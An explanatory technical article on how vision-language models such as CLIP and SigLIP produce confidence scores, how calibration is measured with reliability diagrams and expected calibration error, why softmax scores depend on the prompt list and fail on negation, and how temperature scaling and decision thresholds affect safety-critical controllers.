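# Confidence scores of vision-language models: calibration, decision thresholds and safe behaviour

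## What is a vision-language model's confidence score, and when does it count as a probability?

Vision-language models are neural networks trained on images and text. Many can output a number for how well a statement fits an image, which engineers use as a confidence score. A robot, a content filter or a training program compares the score with a fixed cut-off and acts on the result.

*Multimodal Pretrained Models for Verifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (Yang, Neary and Topcu, 2023) describes a controller for a machine at a pedestrian crossing that must decide from one camera image whether the traffic light is green. A vision model scores the proposition "the traffic light is green", where a proposition is a statement about the image that is either true or false. The controller treats the proposition as true if the score is above 0.45, the accept threshold, and as false if it is below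 0.2, the reject threshold. Between the two thresholds the controller abstains, which means it stays in its current state and takes no action. In one street photograph, the model mistook a red light for green with a score of 0.4, so the controller waited, whereas with a single threshold of 0.3 it would have crossed on red.

Whether it is sensible to wait at a score of 0.4 depends on how often lights with that score turn out to be green. The score alone does not establish that frequency, because of how models produce scores.

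### Where the number comes from

OpenAI researchers introduced CLIP, the model behind much of the work on these scores, in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). It has two networks, an image encoder that turns a picture into a vector and a text encoder that turns a sentence into a vector of the same length. Training on captioned images moved the vectors of matching images and captions closer together and those of mismatched ones further apart. The similarity score of an image and a text is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and it tends to be higher when the text is a better caption for the image.

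To get from cosines to something that looks like a probability, the user writes a list of prompts, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat". The program multiplies each prompt's cosine by about 100 and applies a softmax, which raises *e* to the power of each result and divides by the total. Levine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Calibration in the Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models*, write this out for an image *x* and a list of *C* prompts:

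$$P(c \mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(100\cos(v(x),t_c)\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{C}\exp\big(100\cos(v(x),t_j)\big)}$$

Here *v(x)* is the image vector and *t_c* is the vector of prompt *c*. Other papers use an equivalent form that divides by a learned "temperature" of about 0.01. *Dynamic Distribution-Aware Uncertainty Tracking in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (2026) still starts from that form.

The factor of 100 turns small differences in cosine into large odds. A cosine advantage of 0.01 becomes odds of 2.7 to 1, and an advantage of 0.05 becomes odds of about 148 to 1. In an example from the usage notes for OpenAI's *CLIP*, the model compares one picture with "a diagram", "a dog" and "a cat" and returns 0.993, 0.004 and 0.003. These scores imply that the cosines for "a diagram" and "a dog" differ by only about 0.055.

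The score depends on which other prompts are on the list. In the same example, removing "a diagram" raises the score for "a dog" to 0.58, even though the picture is the same. Softmax divides a total of 1 among the listed prompts, so a lone prompt always scores exactly 1. To get a useful score for "the traffic light is green", the user has to add a rival such as "the traffic light is red", and the choice of rival affects the score. SigLIP, a close relative of CLIP, scores each image-text pair separately, so other prompts don't affect the result. *Language as a Label* (2025), which compared both kinds of model on photographs of everyday postures, treats the SigLIP score as a measure of affinity between image and text, not as a calibrated class probability.

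Some confidence scores don't use this cosine. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-vocabulary detector from Meta, which searches an image for any phrase the user types. The detector estimates the probability that the phrase applies anywhere in the image, then multiplies it by a separate match score for each candidate region. For a model that answers questions, the score can be the probability of the word "yes". *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) uses this probability to measure whether a picture fits a description. A model can also write its confidence as part of its answer. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) prompts for two whole numbers from 0 to 10, one for the visual reading and one for the reasoning.

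### Calibration, and how to measure it

All of these numbers fit on a scale from 0 to 1, which does not make them probabilities. For that, frequencies have to bear them out. Write *s(X)* for the score that a proposition receives on a randomly drawn image *X*. The score is calibrated if, for every value *q*,

$$\Pr(\text{the proposition is true} \mid s(X)=q)=q$$

Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, explain calibration with the example of a weather forecaster. If the forecaster is calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days given a 0.7 chance of rain, but no single day can show whether 0.7 was the right figure. Calibration is therefore a property of a score over a population of cases, and a score of 0.4 on one photograph cannot be called calibrated or miscalibrated on its own.

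Suppose a model scores the statement "the traffic light is green" on 20 images, and a person then checks each image. The table below sorts the scores, which are invented, into three bins of equal width.

| Bin | Scores where the light was green | Scores where it was not | Mean score | Share green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.22 | 0.10 | 1/8 = 0.125 |
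| 0.33 to 0.67 | 0.45, 0.64 | 0.36, 0.55 | 0.50 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.67 to 1 | 0.82, 0.91, 0.93, 0.95, 0.96, 0.98 | 0.78, 0.87 | 0.90 | 6/8 = 0.75 |

A reliability diagram plots the last two columns, with the mean score on the horizontal axis and the share of true cases on the vertical axis. If the scores are perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means overconfidence. Here the middle bin is on the diagonal, the lowest bin is slightly above it, and the top bin is well below it, with a true share of 0.75 instead of 0.90. Researchers often add a histogram of the number of cases in each bin, because a gap in a bin with many cases affects more decisions than the same gap in a bin with few.

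Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one figure. It is the average gap between mean score and share true, with each of the *M* bins weighted by the number of cases *n_m* that it holds out of *n*:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\,\text{share true}_m-\text{mean score}_m\,\big|$$

For the 20 images, the weighted average is (8/20 × 0.025) + (4/20 × 0) + (8/20 × 0.15) = 0.07. The scores are off by seven percentage points on average, and six of those points come from the top bin.

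The ECE depends on how the scores are binned. With all 20 images in one bin, it is 0.05, the difference between the mean score of 0.50 and the share of 0.45, because errors in opposite directions cancel. With one image per bin, it rises to 0.27, because the share in each bin can only be 0 or 1. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, adds that recent models tend to produce high scores, so the last few bins often hold most of the cases and get most of the weight in the average. There is no agreed number of bins. Levine and colleagues used ten of equal width, while Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used 100 with equal numbers of images in each. A small difference between two papers' ECE figures may therefore reflect only their choice of bins.

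### The top answer and every other proposition

The calculation above used the same proposition for every image. For most published ECE figures, researchers instead keep only the highest-scoring answer on each image's list and check whether, for example, answers with confidence 0.8 are right 80% of the time. Minderer and colleagues call this condition slightly weaker but more practical than calibration of the whole list of probabilities.

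The difference matters for a safety rule. Suppose a model answers "green" on half of all images and "red" on the other half, always with confidence 0.6. The "green" answers are right 20% of the time and the "red" answers are always right. Overall accuracy is 60%, so the ECE of the top answer is zero, but a machine that crosses on "green" is wrong 80% of the time. Gupta and Ramdas constructed this case using diseases instead of traffic lights, then found a milder version in a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Among answers with confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, average accuracy matched average confidence almost exactly, but accuracy was about 20% when the model predicted one particular class and about 90% when it predicted another.

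Top-answer ECE also ignores the scores of all answers except the top one. Pavlovic gives the example of a self-driving car whose model must distinguish between a person, an animal and an empty road. Two models may give "no creature" the same top score but divide the remainder differently between "person" and "animal". The car should perhaps behave differently in the two cases, but the metric doesn't distinguish them.

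A safety rule such as "stop if a pedestrian is in the crossing" has to work even when "pedestrian" scores 0.2 and "empty crossing" scores 0.7, so someone must have checked how often a pedestrian is present when "pedestrian" scores 0.2. This requires testing the calibration equation separately for each proposition in the rule, and each test is an ordinary yes-or-no problem. The literature calls this requirement class-wise calibration. It is weaker than requiring the entire list of probabilities to be jointly correct, which Gupta and Ramdas describe as infeasible to achieve or verify with even four or five classes.

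### What the thresholds make of the scores

The machine now acts on the 20 images, with an accept threshold of 0.7 and a reject threshold of 0.3. It accepts eight images as green, rejects eight and abstains on the four with scores between the thresholds. The light was green in six of the eight accepted images, so precision, the share of accepted propositions that are true, is 6/8 = 0.75. The light was green in nine of the 20 images, so recall, the share of true propositions that the machine accepts, is 6/9 = 0.67.

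Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, supply the vocabulary for abstention. Coverage is the share of cases on which the system decides, here 16/20 = 0.80. Selective risk is the error rate among those decisions:

$$\text{selective risk}=\frac{\text{wrong decisions}}{\text{decisions made}}=\frac{2+1}{16}\approx 0.19$$

Two of the three errors are worse because they send the machine into the road without a green light. The third, rejecting a green light, only makes it wait. Selective risk counts all three equally, which is a reason to read it alongside precision.

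Raising the accept threshold to 0.9 leaves five accepted images, all of them green. Precision rises to 1 and selective risk falls to 1/13, or 0.08, while recall drops to 0.56 and coverage to 0.65. Five out of five is weak evidence of high precision, because a machine with a true precision of 0.55 would accept all five correctly about one time in twenty.

None of these four measures requires the score to be a probability. Geifman and El-Yaniv state that a confidence function only has to rank cases coherently. If all 20 scores and both thresholds are halved, the machine's decisions stay the same, as do precision, recall, coverage and selective risk, but the ECE rises from 0.07 to 0.20. An engineer with enough labelled images to set the thresholds can therefore use badly calibrated scores. Calibration becomes useful when someone wants to read a score of 0.9 as a 10% chance of error, or to use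 one threshold for many propositions without labelling images for each. Carion and colleagues note that average precision, the usual metric for detectors, does not measure calibration, and that models that do well on it can be hard to use in practice. They therefore counted only predictions with confidence above 0.5, to mimic a user who has to set a threshold.

A score can also be well calibrated without being useful. Suppose the model reports 0.45 for all 20 images. The light was green in nine of them, exactly 45%, so the ECE is zero, better than the 0.07 of the original scores. But 0.45 lies between the two thresholds, so the machine always abstains and never crosses the road.

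Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, tried this trick on a widely downloaded image classifier. They measured its average accuracy on 10,000 labelled images and reported that number as the confidence of every answer on 40,000 others. The answers did not change, so accuracy stayed at 85.14%, but ECE fell from 9.42% to 0.18%. Temperature scaling, a standard repair that divides the model's raw scores by one fitted number, reduced ECE only to 2.59%. In a paper that reported only accuracy and ECE, the trick would therefore look like the better method, even though it gives every answer the same confidence. Chidambaram and Ge list several influential papers that report little else.

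They recommend publishing, alongside ECE, a measure that also reflects how well a score tells cases apart. One is the negative log-likelihood, which penalises a model for giving the true outcome a low probability. On that measure, the constant score did far worse than temperature scaling, 1.45 against 0.57. Another is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between each score and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better, and on the 20 traffic lights it is 0.15 for the original scores and 0.25 for the constant 0.45.

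## What does a CLIP similarity score measure?

The cosine between an image and a text, multiplied by CLIP's scale factor of about 100, estimates the logarithm of a ratio, up to an additive constant. The ratio is the probability that the text is the caption of this image, divided by the probability that it is the caption of an image picked at random. If the ratio is 50, the text is 50 times more likely to accompany this image than a random one. CLIP's training makes the scores estimate this ratio, which explains much of what goes wrong when people read them as probabilities.

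### From the training loss to a ratio

CLIP learns from batches of *N* images and their *N* captions. For each image, the model assigns a probability to each caption in the batch, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct one. The other half of the loss does the same for each caption, with the model assigning probabilities to the *N* images. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (Uchiyama, Yanagi and colleagues, 2025) starts from the best predictions any model could make on this task.

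Write *p(t | x)* for the probability that image *x* has the caption *t*, and *p(t)* for the share of all images that have it. One caption in the batch came with *x*, so it is a draw from *p(t | x)*. The others came with other images, so they are draws from *p(t)*. If caption *j* is the right one, the probability of getting exactly this set of captions is

$$p(t_j \mid x)\prod_{l\neq j}p(t_l)$$

Each caption is equally likely to be the right one beforehand. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is caption *j* is therefore this product divided by the sum of the *N* products of the same kind. Dividing top and bottom by the product of all the *p(t_l)* leaves only ratios:

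$$\Pr(\text{caption } j \text{ is right})=\frac{p(t_j \mid x)/p(t_j)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}p(t_k \mid x)/p(t_k)}$$

CLIP's own answer is the softmax of the scaled cosines *a* cos(*x*, *t_j*), where *a* is the scale factor. The average loss is lowest when the two answers agree for every possible set of captions. For that, exp(*a* cos) has to be proportional to the ratio, with a factor that may differ between images but not between texts. Calling this factor *Z(x)* gives

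$$\frac{p(t \mid x)}{p(t)}=\frac{\exp\big(a\cos(x,t)\big)}{Z(x)}$$

Because the probabilities *p(t | x)* must add up to 1 over all texts, *Z(x)* is the average of exp(*a* cos(*x*, *t*)) over captions drawn at random from the training data. Statisticians call *p(t | x)* / *p(t)* a density ratio, and its logarithm the pointwise mutual information of image and text. A ratio of 1 means that the image makes the caption neither more nor less likely.

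The derivation assumes a model flexible enough to reach the lowest possible loss. The ratios it yields describe the training data, including any biases in that data. Uchiyama and colleagues tested the derivation on artificial data with known ratios, using class labels as captions and random points clustered around a centre for each label as images. Small encoders trained with CLIP's loss recovered the ratios with an R² of at least 0.99 in all ten settings.

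For real photographs, nobody knows the true ratios, so the evidence is indirect. Uchiyama and colleagues trained a new CLIP model, weighting each image by its estimated ratio for the prompt "A photo of pets". Partway through training, it recognised pet breeds 2 to 8 percentage points more accurately than a model trained without this weighting. They had to lower the scale factor from almost 100 to 10 to keep the numbers manageable, so the result supports the ordering of the ratios more than their size.

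### What is missing before the ratio becomes a probability

Rearranging the last equation shows what else a user would need:

$$p(t \mid x)=p(t)\times\frac{\exp\big(a\cos(x,t)\big)}{Z(x)}$$

The cosine supplies only the exponential, so the base rate of the text, *p(t)*, must come from another source. Suppose one text is the caption of half of all images, another is the caption of one in 10,000, and both have a ratio of 1.8 for a given image. Their cosines are the same, but the first has a 90% chance of being the image's caption and the second has a 0.018% chance. CLIP does not output *p(t)*, and researchers outside OpenAI cannot estimate it by counting captions in CLIP's training data, which is private.

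The score also leaves out the image's normaliser, *Z(x)*. In a perfectly trained CLIP, *Z(x)* would be the same for every image, because the caption-to-image half of the loss allows a factor that depends only on the text, and the two halves can agree only if the factor is constant. In real models it varies between images. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) report in *Know-Thy-Not* that some images have high similarity to every concept, so a single cut-off on the cosine produces false positives. They instead compare a concept's cosine with the same image's cosine for other concepts in the query.

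Even with both missing pieces, the result would be the probability that the text is the image's caption, not the probability that the text is true. Someone who photographs a busy crossing might caption it "Friday evening in town". "The traffic light is green", "the road is wet" and "there is a kerb" may all be true of the picture, but each has almost no chance of being its caption. Caption probabilities add up to 1 over all texts, so these three statements cannot each have a caption probability near 1, even though each can have probability 1 of being true.

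Training on random batches also does little to teach the model to get details right. If the correct caption is "a cyclist waiting at a red light" and the others describe kitchens and beaches, the model can pick the correct one without using the colour of the light. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about scores learned from captions of other images. Such scores measure whether image and text share a topic, and can be equal for an accurate and an inaccurate description.

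Li and colleagues trained a small scoring layer on top of a frozen Qwen3-VL model. When the wrong captions all came from other images, the layer sorted 99% of its training pairs correctly but did worse than the untrained model on a benchmark of response quality. When the wrong captions were made by changing one fact, such as a red fence to a blue one, the layer did better than the untrained model. Li and colleagues attribute the first result partly to the layer using caption length and style as shortcuts, so it isn't a clean test of the topic explanation. It does show that a model may learn little from telling unrelated captions apart.

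### How the other prompts change the score

In a softmax over a list of prompts, the image's normaliser appears in every term and cancels, so it does not affect the output. But the softmax still does not include the prompts' base rates, and in effect treats them as equal. Its output for each prompt is the probability that the prompt is the caption, provided that exactly one prompt on the list is the caption and all were equally likely before anyone saw the image.

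Suppose "the traffic light is green" has a cosine similarity of 0.27 with an image and "the traffic light is red" has 0.24. The gap of 0.03 gives odds of about 20 to 1, so the first prompt scores 95%. If captions about red lights were nine times as common as captions about green ones, the correct figure would be 69%. The table shows how the 95% changes with the list of prompts.

| Cosines on the list | What the user changed | Score of the first prompt |
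|---|---|---|
| 0.27, 0.24 | Nothing | 95% |
| 0.27, 0.24, 0.26 | Added a third prompt that fits fairly well | 71% |
| 0.27, 0.24, 0.27 | Added a rewording of the first prompt | 49% |
| 0.17, 0.14 | Swapped in two prompts that both fit badly | 95% |

The first three rows have the same image and first prompt, so the cosine similarity between them is also the same. Yet a system with an acceptance threshold of 0.9 would accept the proposition with the first list of prompts and not with the second or third. In the rewording case, the two prompts mean the same thing, and the score is split between them only because a softmax treats all prompts as mutually exclusive.

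The same thing happens whenever several descriptions can be true of the same picture. *Get well adjusted confidence scores from similarity of CLIP encodings*, a question on a Hugging Face forum, describes scoring pictures against the words "elephant", "tiger" and "giraffe". The user found that the softmax worked very well for pictures of one animal but made no sense for a picture with both an elephant and a giraffe. If both words have a cosine similarity of 0.27, the softmax gives them equal scores, so neither can score more than 50%, even when both animals are clearly visible.

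The last row of the table shows the opposite problem, where no prompt on the list is true. A softmax depends only on the differences between cosines, so 0.17 against 0.14 gives the same 95% as 0.27 against 0.24. For a photograph of a kitchen, either "green" or "red" will therefore still rank first, sometimes with a high score. A user can add a prompt for "something else", but its cosine then affects the scores of all the other prompts.

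### What SigLIP's output is a probability of

SigLIP, the relative of CLIP that scores each pair separately, avoids the list by changing the training question. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, have the model decide for every image and every text in the batch whether the two belong together. Its answer is

$$\sigma\big(a\cos(x,t)+b\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

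where the scale *a* and the bias *b* are numbers that the model learns. The loss over a batch of *N* images and *N* captions is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\sigma\Big(z_{ij}\big(a\cos(x_i,t_j)+b\big)\Big)$$

with *z_ij* equal to 1 if image *i* and text *j* came together and −1 if they did not. Each term depends on one pair only.

Bayes' rule again gives the ideal answer. Suppose that training shows each image with its own caption and *ν* captions from other images. Uchiyama and colleagues show that the lowest loss requires

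$$\sigma\big(a\cos(x,t)+b\big)=\frac{p(t \mid x)}{p(t \mid x)+\nu\,p(t)}=\frac{r}{r+\nu},\qquad r=\frac{p(t \mid x)}{p(t)}$$

The output is thus the probability that a text came with the image, if the text was drawn from a mixture of one genuine caption for every *ν* random ones. The batch size sets the base rate, 1/(1 + *ν*), because each image is compared with its own caption and *N* − 1 others. Zhai and colleagues found a batch of about 32,000 to be sufficient. At that size, a text that is 1,000 times more common with this image than in general should score 1,000/33,000, or 3%. With only one random caption for each genuine one, the same pair should score 99.9%.

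Zhai and colleagues start the bias *b* at −10 to reflect this imbalance. A pair with a cosine near zero then starts with a match probability of about 1 in 22,000, close to the share of matching pairs in a large batch. Without the bias, the many mismatched pairs would dominate the first steps of training.

A user who knows the share of matching pairs in their own setting can correct for the artificial base rate by adding a constant before applying the sigmoid. But "matching" still means that the text is the image's own caption. Training labels every other caption in the batch as a mismatch, even if it describes the image correctly. Zhai and colleagues call this assumption noisy and imperfect.

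A single similarity cut-off for all images is easier to justify for SigLIP than for CLIP. *Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2025) proves that SigLIP's sigmoid loss can fall to zero only if every matching pair has a higher cosine than every mismatched pair, so that one cut-off separates the two groups. The image-to-text half of CLIP's loss can fall to zero even if each image needs a different cut-off. The paper also reports that a SigLIP model came close to having a single cut-off on the ImageNet validation set, which consists of photographs in 1,000 classes.

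That advantage is weaker in practice for two reasons. In the artificial test by Uchiyama and colleagues, encoders trained with SigLIP's loss recovered the known ratios much less reliably than those trained with CLIP's, with R² between 0.09 and 0.99. Mantini and Shah (2026) also point out in *BiCLIP* that people typically put SigLIP's scores through a softmax for classification, which brings back the dependence on the list.

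### Why one cosine cut-off does not suit every prompt

The simplest way to do without a list is to accept any proposition whose cosine exceeds a fixed value. The user on the Hugging Face forum tried something similar by applying a sigmoid directly to CLIP's cosines. Correct words scored about 0.56 and wrong ones about 0.54, which correspond to cosines of roughly 0.24 and 0.16.

Cosines crowd together like this because image vectors and text vectors occupy separate regions of the shared space, a pattern called the modality gap. The cosine between an image and even a perfect caption therefore stays far below 1. Bangachev and colleagues found that a flat boundary perfectly separated image vectors from text vectors in all eight SigLIP models they tried. Mantini and Shah measured the resulting overlap between the distributions for matching and mismatched pairs. For CLIP on DTD, a dataset of textures,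 the overlap was 0.539, where 1 would mean identical distributions.

It helps to stretch the scale with a sigmoid, as Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026) do in *Similarity Is Not Logic*. For models of the CLIP family, they use σ(30 × (cosine − 0.22)), with a fitted centre and slope. This would turn the forum user's 0.24 and 0.16 into about 0.65 and 0.14. For SigLIP 2, a newer version of SigLIP, they fitted a centre of 0.05. Kim and colleagues show a SigLIP 2 search whose five best matches all had cosines of about 0.15, so a cut-off of 0.22 carried over from CLIP could reject nearly everything.

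This formula still applies one centre to every prompt, although average similarity differs between prompts. Ge, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Zero-shot Generalization and Robustness of Multi-modal Models*, averaged CLIP's cosines for each of the 1,000 ImageNet class names. "Fig", the fruit, had the highest average. They suspect this is because the training data contain many illustrations of all kinds with captions that use "fig" as short for "figure". A cut-off that works for other classes would accept "fig" too often.

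Even a perfect model would have some offset between prompts. Over all images, the ratio for any text averages exactly 1, but its logarithm averages zero only if the text fits every image equally well. The fewer images a text fits, the lower the average logarithm, so a vague prompt has a higher typical cosine than a specific one. Uchiyama and colleagues ranked the captions in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, by how much each one narrows down the images it could belong to. Several copies of "There is no image here to provide a caption for" ranked near the bottom. Annotators had apparently typed this when a picture failed to load.

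The wording of a prompt shifts its score regardless of the image. Ge and colleagues found that CLIP misclassified 96% of the images labelled "tusker" as other elephant classes, such as "Asian elephant". Adding the word "elephant" to the prompt fixed such errors. CLIP also misclassified 91% of the "screw" images as "metal nail", perhaps because only one of the two names contains the word "metal". Because the size of the score was unreliable, Ge and colleagues looked for images whose top answer changed when they reworded the prompts or flipped the picture. CLIP was right on 22% of these, compared with 64% of all images.

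### Negation

CLIP handles negation badly, so comparing its scores for "the traffic light is green" and "the traffic light is not green" is an unreliable way to tell which is true, even though exactly one of them must be. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) tests this with *NegBench*, where the model chooses among four descriptions of an image. On photographs from the VOC2007 dataset, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct description said what was present, and 3% when it only said what was absent. Random guessing would give 25%. Neither larger CLIP models nor SigLIP did better overall. *Negation Through Affirmation* (Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar, 2026) reports the same pattern on COCO, with accuracies of 69.1% and 6.8%.

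Alshehri and colleagues measured how the word "no" affects similarity scores. For many kinds of object, they ranked COCO photographs by their cosine similarity to "a X" and again to "no X". The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.94. For "no X", a photograph without the object scored higher than one with it only 11% of the time. The best of six models with further training, most of them trained specifically on negation, reached 19%.

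Part of the explanation is that at most 0.7% of captions contain negation, according to *Not Just What's There* (2026). Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) add in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* that a batch rarely contains both "a dog on the grass" and "a dog not on the grass", so a model can do well in training by matching the nouns. Even a perfect estimate of the caption ratio would not behave like a truth value for negated captions, because people seldom caption a picture with what is missing from it.

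Kim and colleagues conclude from a simplified model that a single text vector for "a cat without a dog" can at best ignore the dog. In their model, an image has a non-negative amount of each concept, and the cosine adds up those amounts with weights set by the text. To favour pictures with no dog, the weight on "dog" would have to be negative. The images paired with such captions contain no dogs, so the part of training that pulls matching pairs together does not affect that weight.

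Other experiments suggest that this limit is too strict. Sammani and colleagues used the internals of CLIP's text encoder to tell captions from their negated versions with at least 99% accuracy, so the encoder does retain information about negation. When Alshehri and colleagues amplified the part of the text vector that the object words do not account for, images without the object outscored images with it 66% of the time, up from 12%. A single vector can therefore express some negation, but far from reliably.

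Scoring the affirmative statement and doing the negation outside the model works much better than putting the negation in the prompt. Alshehri and colleagues used their fitted sigmoid to turn the cosine for "a X" into a score *p*, then used 1 − *p* as the score for "no X". Images without the object then scored higher than images with it 89% of the time. A softmax over the prompts "not X" and "X" uses only the difference between their text vectors, and that difference pointed the right way just 70% of the time.

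CLIP also handles "and" and "or" poorly. Swapping one word for the other barely changed the rankings, and for "A and B", images with both objects had the highest average score in only 60% of the object pairs tested. Alshehri and colleagues therefore score each object separately and combine the results by rule. On their own benchmark of logical statements, this raised CLIP's accuracy from 58.3% to 85.5%. With this method, accuracy was 90.4% for objects that CLIP detects reliably and 76.0% for those it detects poorly.

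A controller with the rule "go if no pedestrian is in the crossing" should therefore score "a pedestrian is in the crossing" and go only when that score is below the reject threshold. Subtracting the score from 1 does not give the probability that no pedestrian is there. The method of Pokhrel and colleagues also scores the affirmative statement, but they say they aim to correct the ranking of descriptions, and they do not offer calibrated probabilities that something is absent.

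## How well do CLIP confidences match accuracy in tests?

When a CLIP model is used "zero-shot", meaning without training on the task at hand, its confidence on standard test sets often differs from its accuracy by around five percentage points on average. For some models the gap exceeds 20 points. Engineers can usually narrow it by dividing the raw scores by one fitted number. Further training to improve accuracy often makes the gap wider.

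### How the finding changed

In 2021, Minderer and colleagues compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families. All were trained on ImageNet except the CLIP models, which were given only the class names. CLIP's expected calibration error (ECE) was low for a model of its accuracy, so they called it well calibrated.

Levine and colleagues concluded that zero-shot CLIP was miscalibrated. They tested nine CLIP models, which covered five image encoders and four public training sets. They averaged each model's expected calibration error (ECE) over three datasets, using several prompts, and these averages ranged from 3.17% to 26.69%.

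Researchers disagree about whether CLIP is well calibrated partly because they apply different standards. *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) still describes CLIP as generally well calibrated and reports an average ECE of 4.33% for OpenAI's model with the ViT-B/16 image encoder. Levine and colleagues measured 4.65% for a model with the same type of encoder and counted it as miscalibrated.

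The models also differed in their training data. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) compared 51 zero-shot CLIP models with 127 ImageNet classifiers. Some of the CLIP models were trained on WIT, OpenAI's private collection, and others on LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. In a plot of calibration against accuracy, the WIT and LAION models fell in separate regions. Models trained on a LAION subset of 80 million pairs were clearly worse calibrated than ordinary ImageNet classifiers. The amount of data mattered too, since models trained on different LAION subsets could have similar accuracy but different ECE.

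Tu and colleagues point out that the 2021 finding was based mainly on models trained on WIT. None of the nine models in Levine and colleagues' results was trained on that data. The 2021 finding therefore applies to OpenAI's own models, but not to every model trained by the same method.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is the standard repair. Let *z_c* be the raw score of prompt *c*, which for CLIP is 100 times the cosine. The method divides every raw score by the same positive number *T* before the softmax:

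$$P_T(c \mid x)=\frac{\exp(z_c/T)}{\sum_{j}\exp(z_j/T)}$$

A *T* above 1 lowers the top answer's confidence, and a *T* below 1 raises it. Changing *T* doesn't change how the prompts rank for a given image, so accuracy stays the same. For CLIP, a *T* of 1.55 has the same effect as lowering the scale factor from 100 to about 65.

To choose *T*, an engineer takes *n* labelled images and finds the value that minimises the average negative log-likelihood of the correct labels *y_i*:

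$$T^{*}=\arg\min_{T}\;-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P_T(y_i \mid x_i)$$

In the earlier example, "the traffic light is green" had a cosine similarity 0.03 higher than its rival's and a confidence of 95%. At *T* = 1.55, the difference in raw scores shrinks from 3 to 1.94, the odds fall to about 7 to 1, and the confidence drops to 87%. If the model had the same 0.03 difference in cosine similarity on 100 images and were right on 87 of them, fitting *T* to those images would give a value of about 1.58 and reduce the average loss from 0.44 to 0.39.

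A controller with an accept threshold of 0.9 would accept the answer before this correction but not after it. With only two prompts, the correction doesn't change how images rank by confidence, so lowering the threshold to about 0.8 would restore exactly the old decisions. With three or more prompts, a new temperature can change which of two images gets the higher confidence, so there may be no single threshold that reproduces the old decisions.

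Levine and colleagues tested whether users could apply the method without labelling images for every new task. For each CLIP model, they fitted one temperature on ImageNet with the prompt "a photo of" followed by the class name. They then used the same temperature with other prompts and on three other datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SUN397, which covers 397 kinds of scene). The table compares this shared temperature with one fitted to labelled examples from the target task.

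| Image encoder and training data | ECE before scaling | Shared temperature | Fitted to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16, LAION-400M | 6.34% | 2.22% | 0.91% |
| ViT-L-14, LAION-2B | 3.17% | 2.38% | 0.85% |
| ViT-B-32, LAION-400M | 4.69% | 3.06% | 1.66% |
| ResNet-50, CC12M | 26.56% | 6.18% | 3.31% |
| ResNet-50, YFCC15M | 26.69% | 7.60% | 2.61% |

The shared temperature helped all nine models, but a fitted temperature always did better. The two ResNet-50 models, which were trained on only 12 and 15 million image-text pairs, still had an ECE above 6% with the shared temperature. The best temperature also varied by model, and was around 1.55 for one plotted model and 1.35 for another.

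### How far a fitted temperature carries over

Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision–Language Models*, repeated this kind of test with 35 models, including CLIP variants, SigLIP and BLIP. Before temperature scaling, these models were not consistently better calibrated than classifiers trained on ImageNet. After scaling, their average ECE fell to 5%, while the ImageNet classifiers' average rose to 15%.

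The temperature also worked on classes and image styles other than those it was fitted on. Tu and colleagues fitted it either on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 or on photographs from DomainNet, which has 345 classes, then tested the models on ImageNet classes shown as drawings, cartoons and sculptures. Both fits brought ECE well below its uncorrected level. Fitting on broad classes such as "bag" and testing on narrow ones such as "backpack" also worked, though slightly less well than fitting on the narrow classes themselves. A temperature fitted with one prompt still worked with other prompts, including some written by a language model.

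ECE stopped improving after 40 to 50 randomly chosen calibration images, even on tests with 1,000 classes, most of which had no image in the calibration set. This is plausible because the method learns only one number. Vector scaling, which fits separate numbers for each class, needed about 5,000 images.

Fifty images are enough to choose a temperature but too few to check the resulting calibration closely. If a model is right 90% of the time, its measured accuracy on 50 images will typically fall between about 82% and 98%.

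Tu and colleagues also tried calibrating without real images. They had GPT-3 describe each class, fed the descriptions to the image generator Stable Diffusion, and fitted the temperature on the resulting pictures, one per class. On sketches from four groups of ImageNet classes, average ECE fell from 17% to 7%. In one group, made up of living things, it was still 12%, down from 22%.

A temperature fitted on one dataset can also worsen calibration on another. *Post-hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports a test in which researchers fitted the temperature of an open CLIP model on ImageNet and applied it to seven other datasets. ECE fell on five of them, most sharply on UCF101, a set of human actions, where it went from 11.52% to 3.61%. It rose on the other two, from 3.91% to 4.74% on photographs of food and from 1.45% to 1.88% on CIFAR-10.

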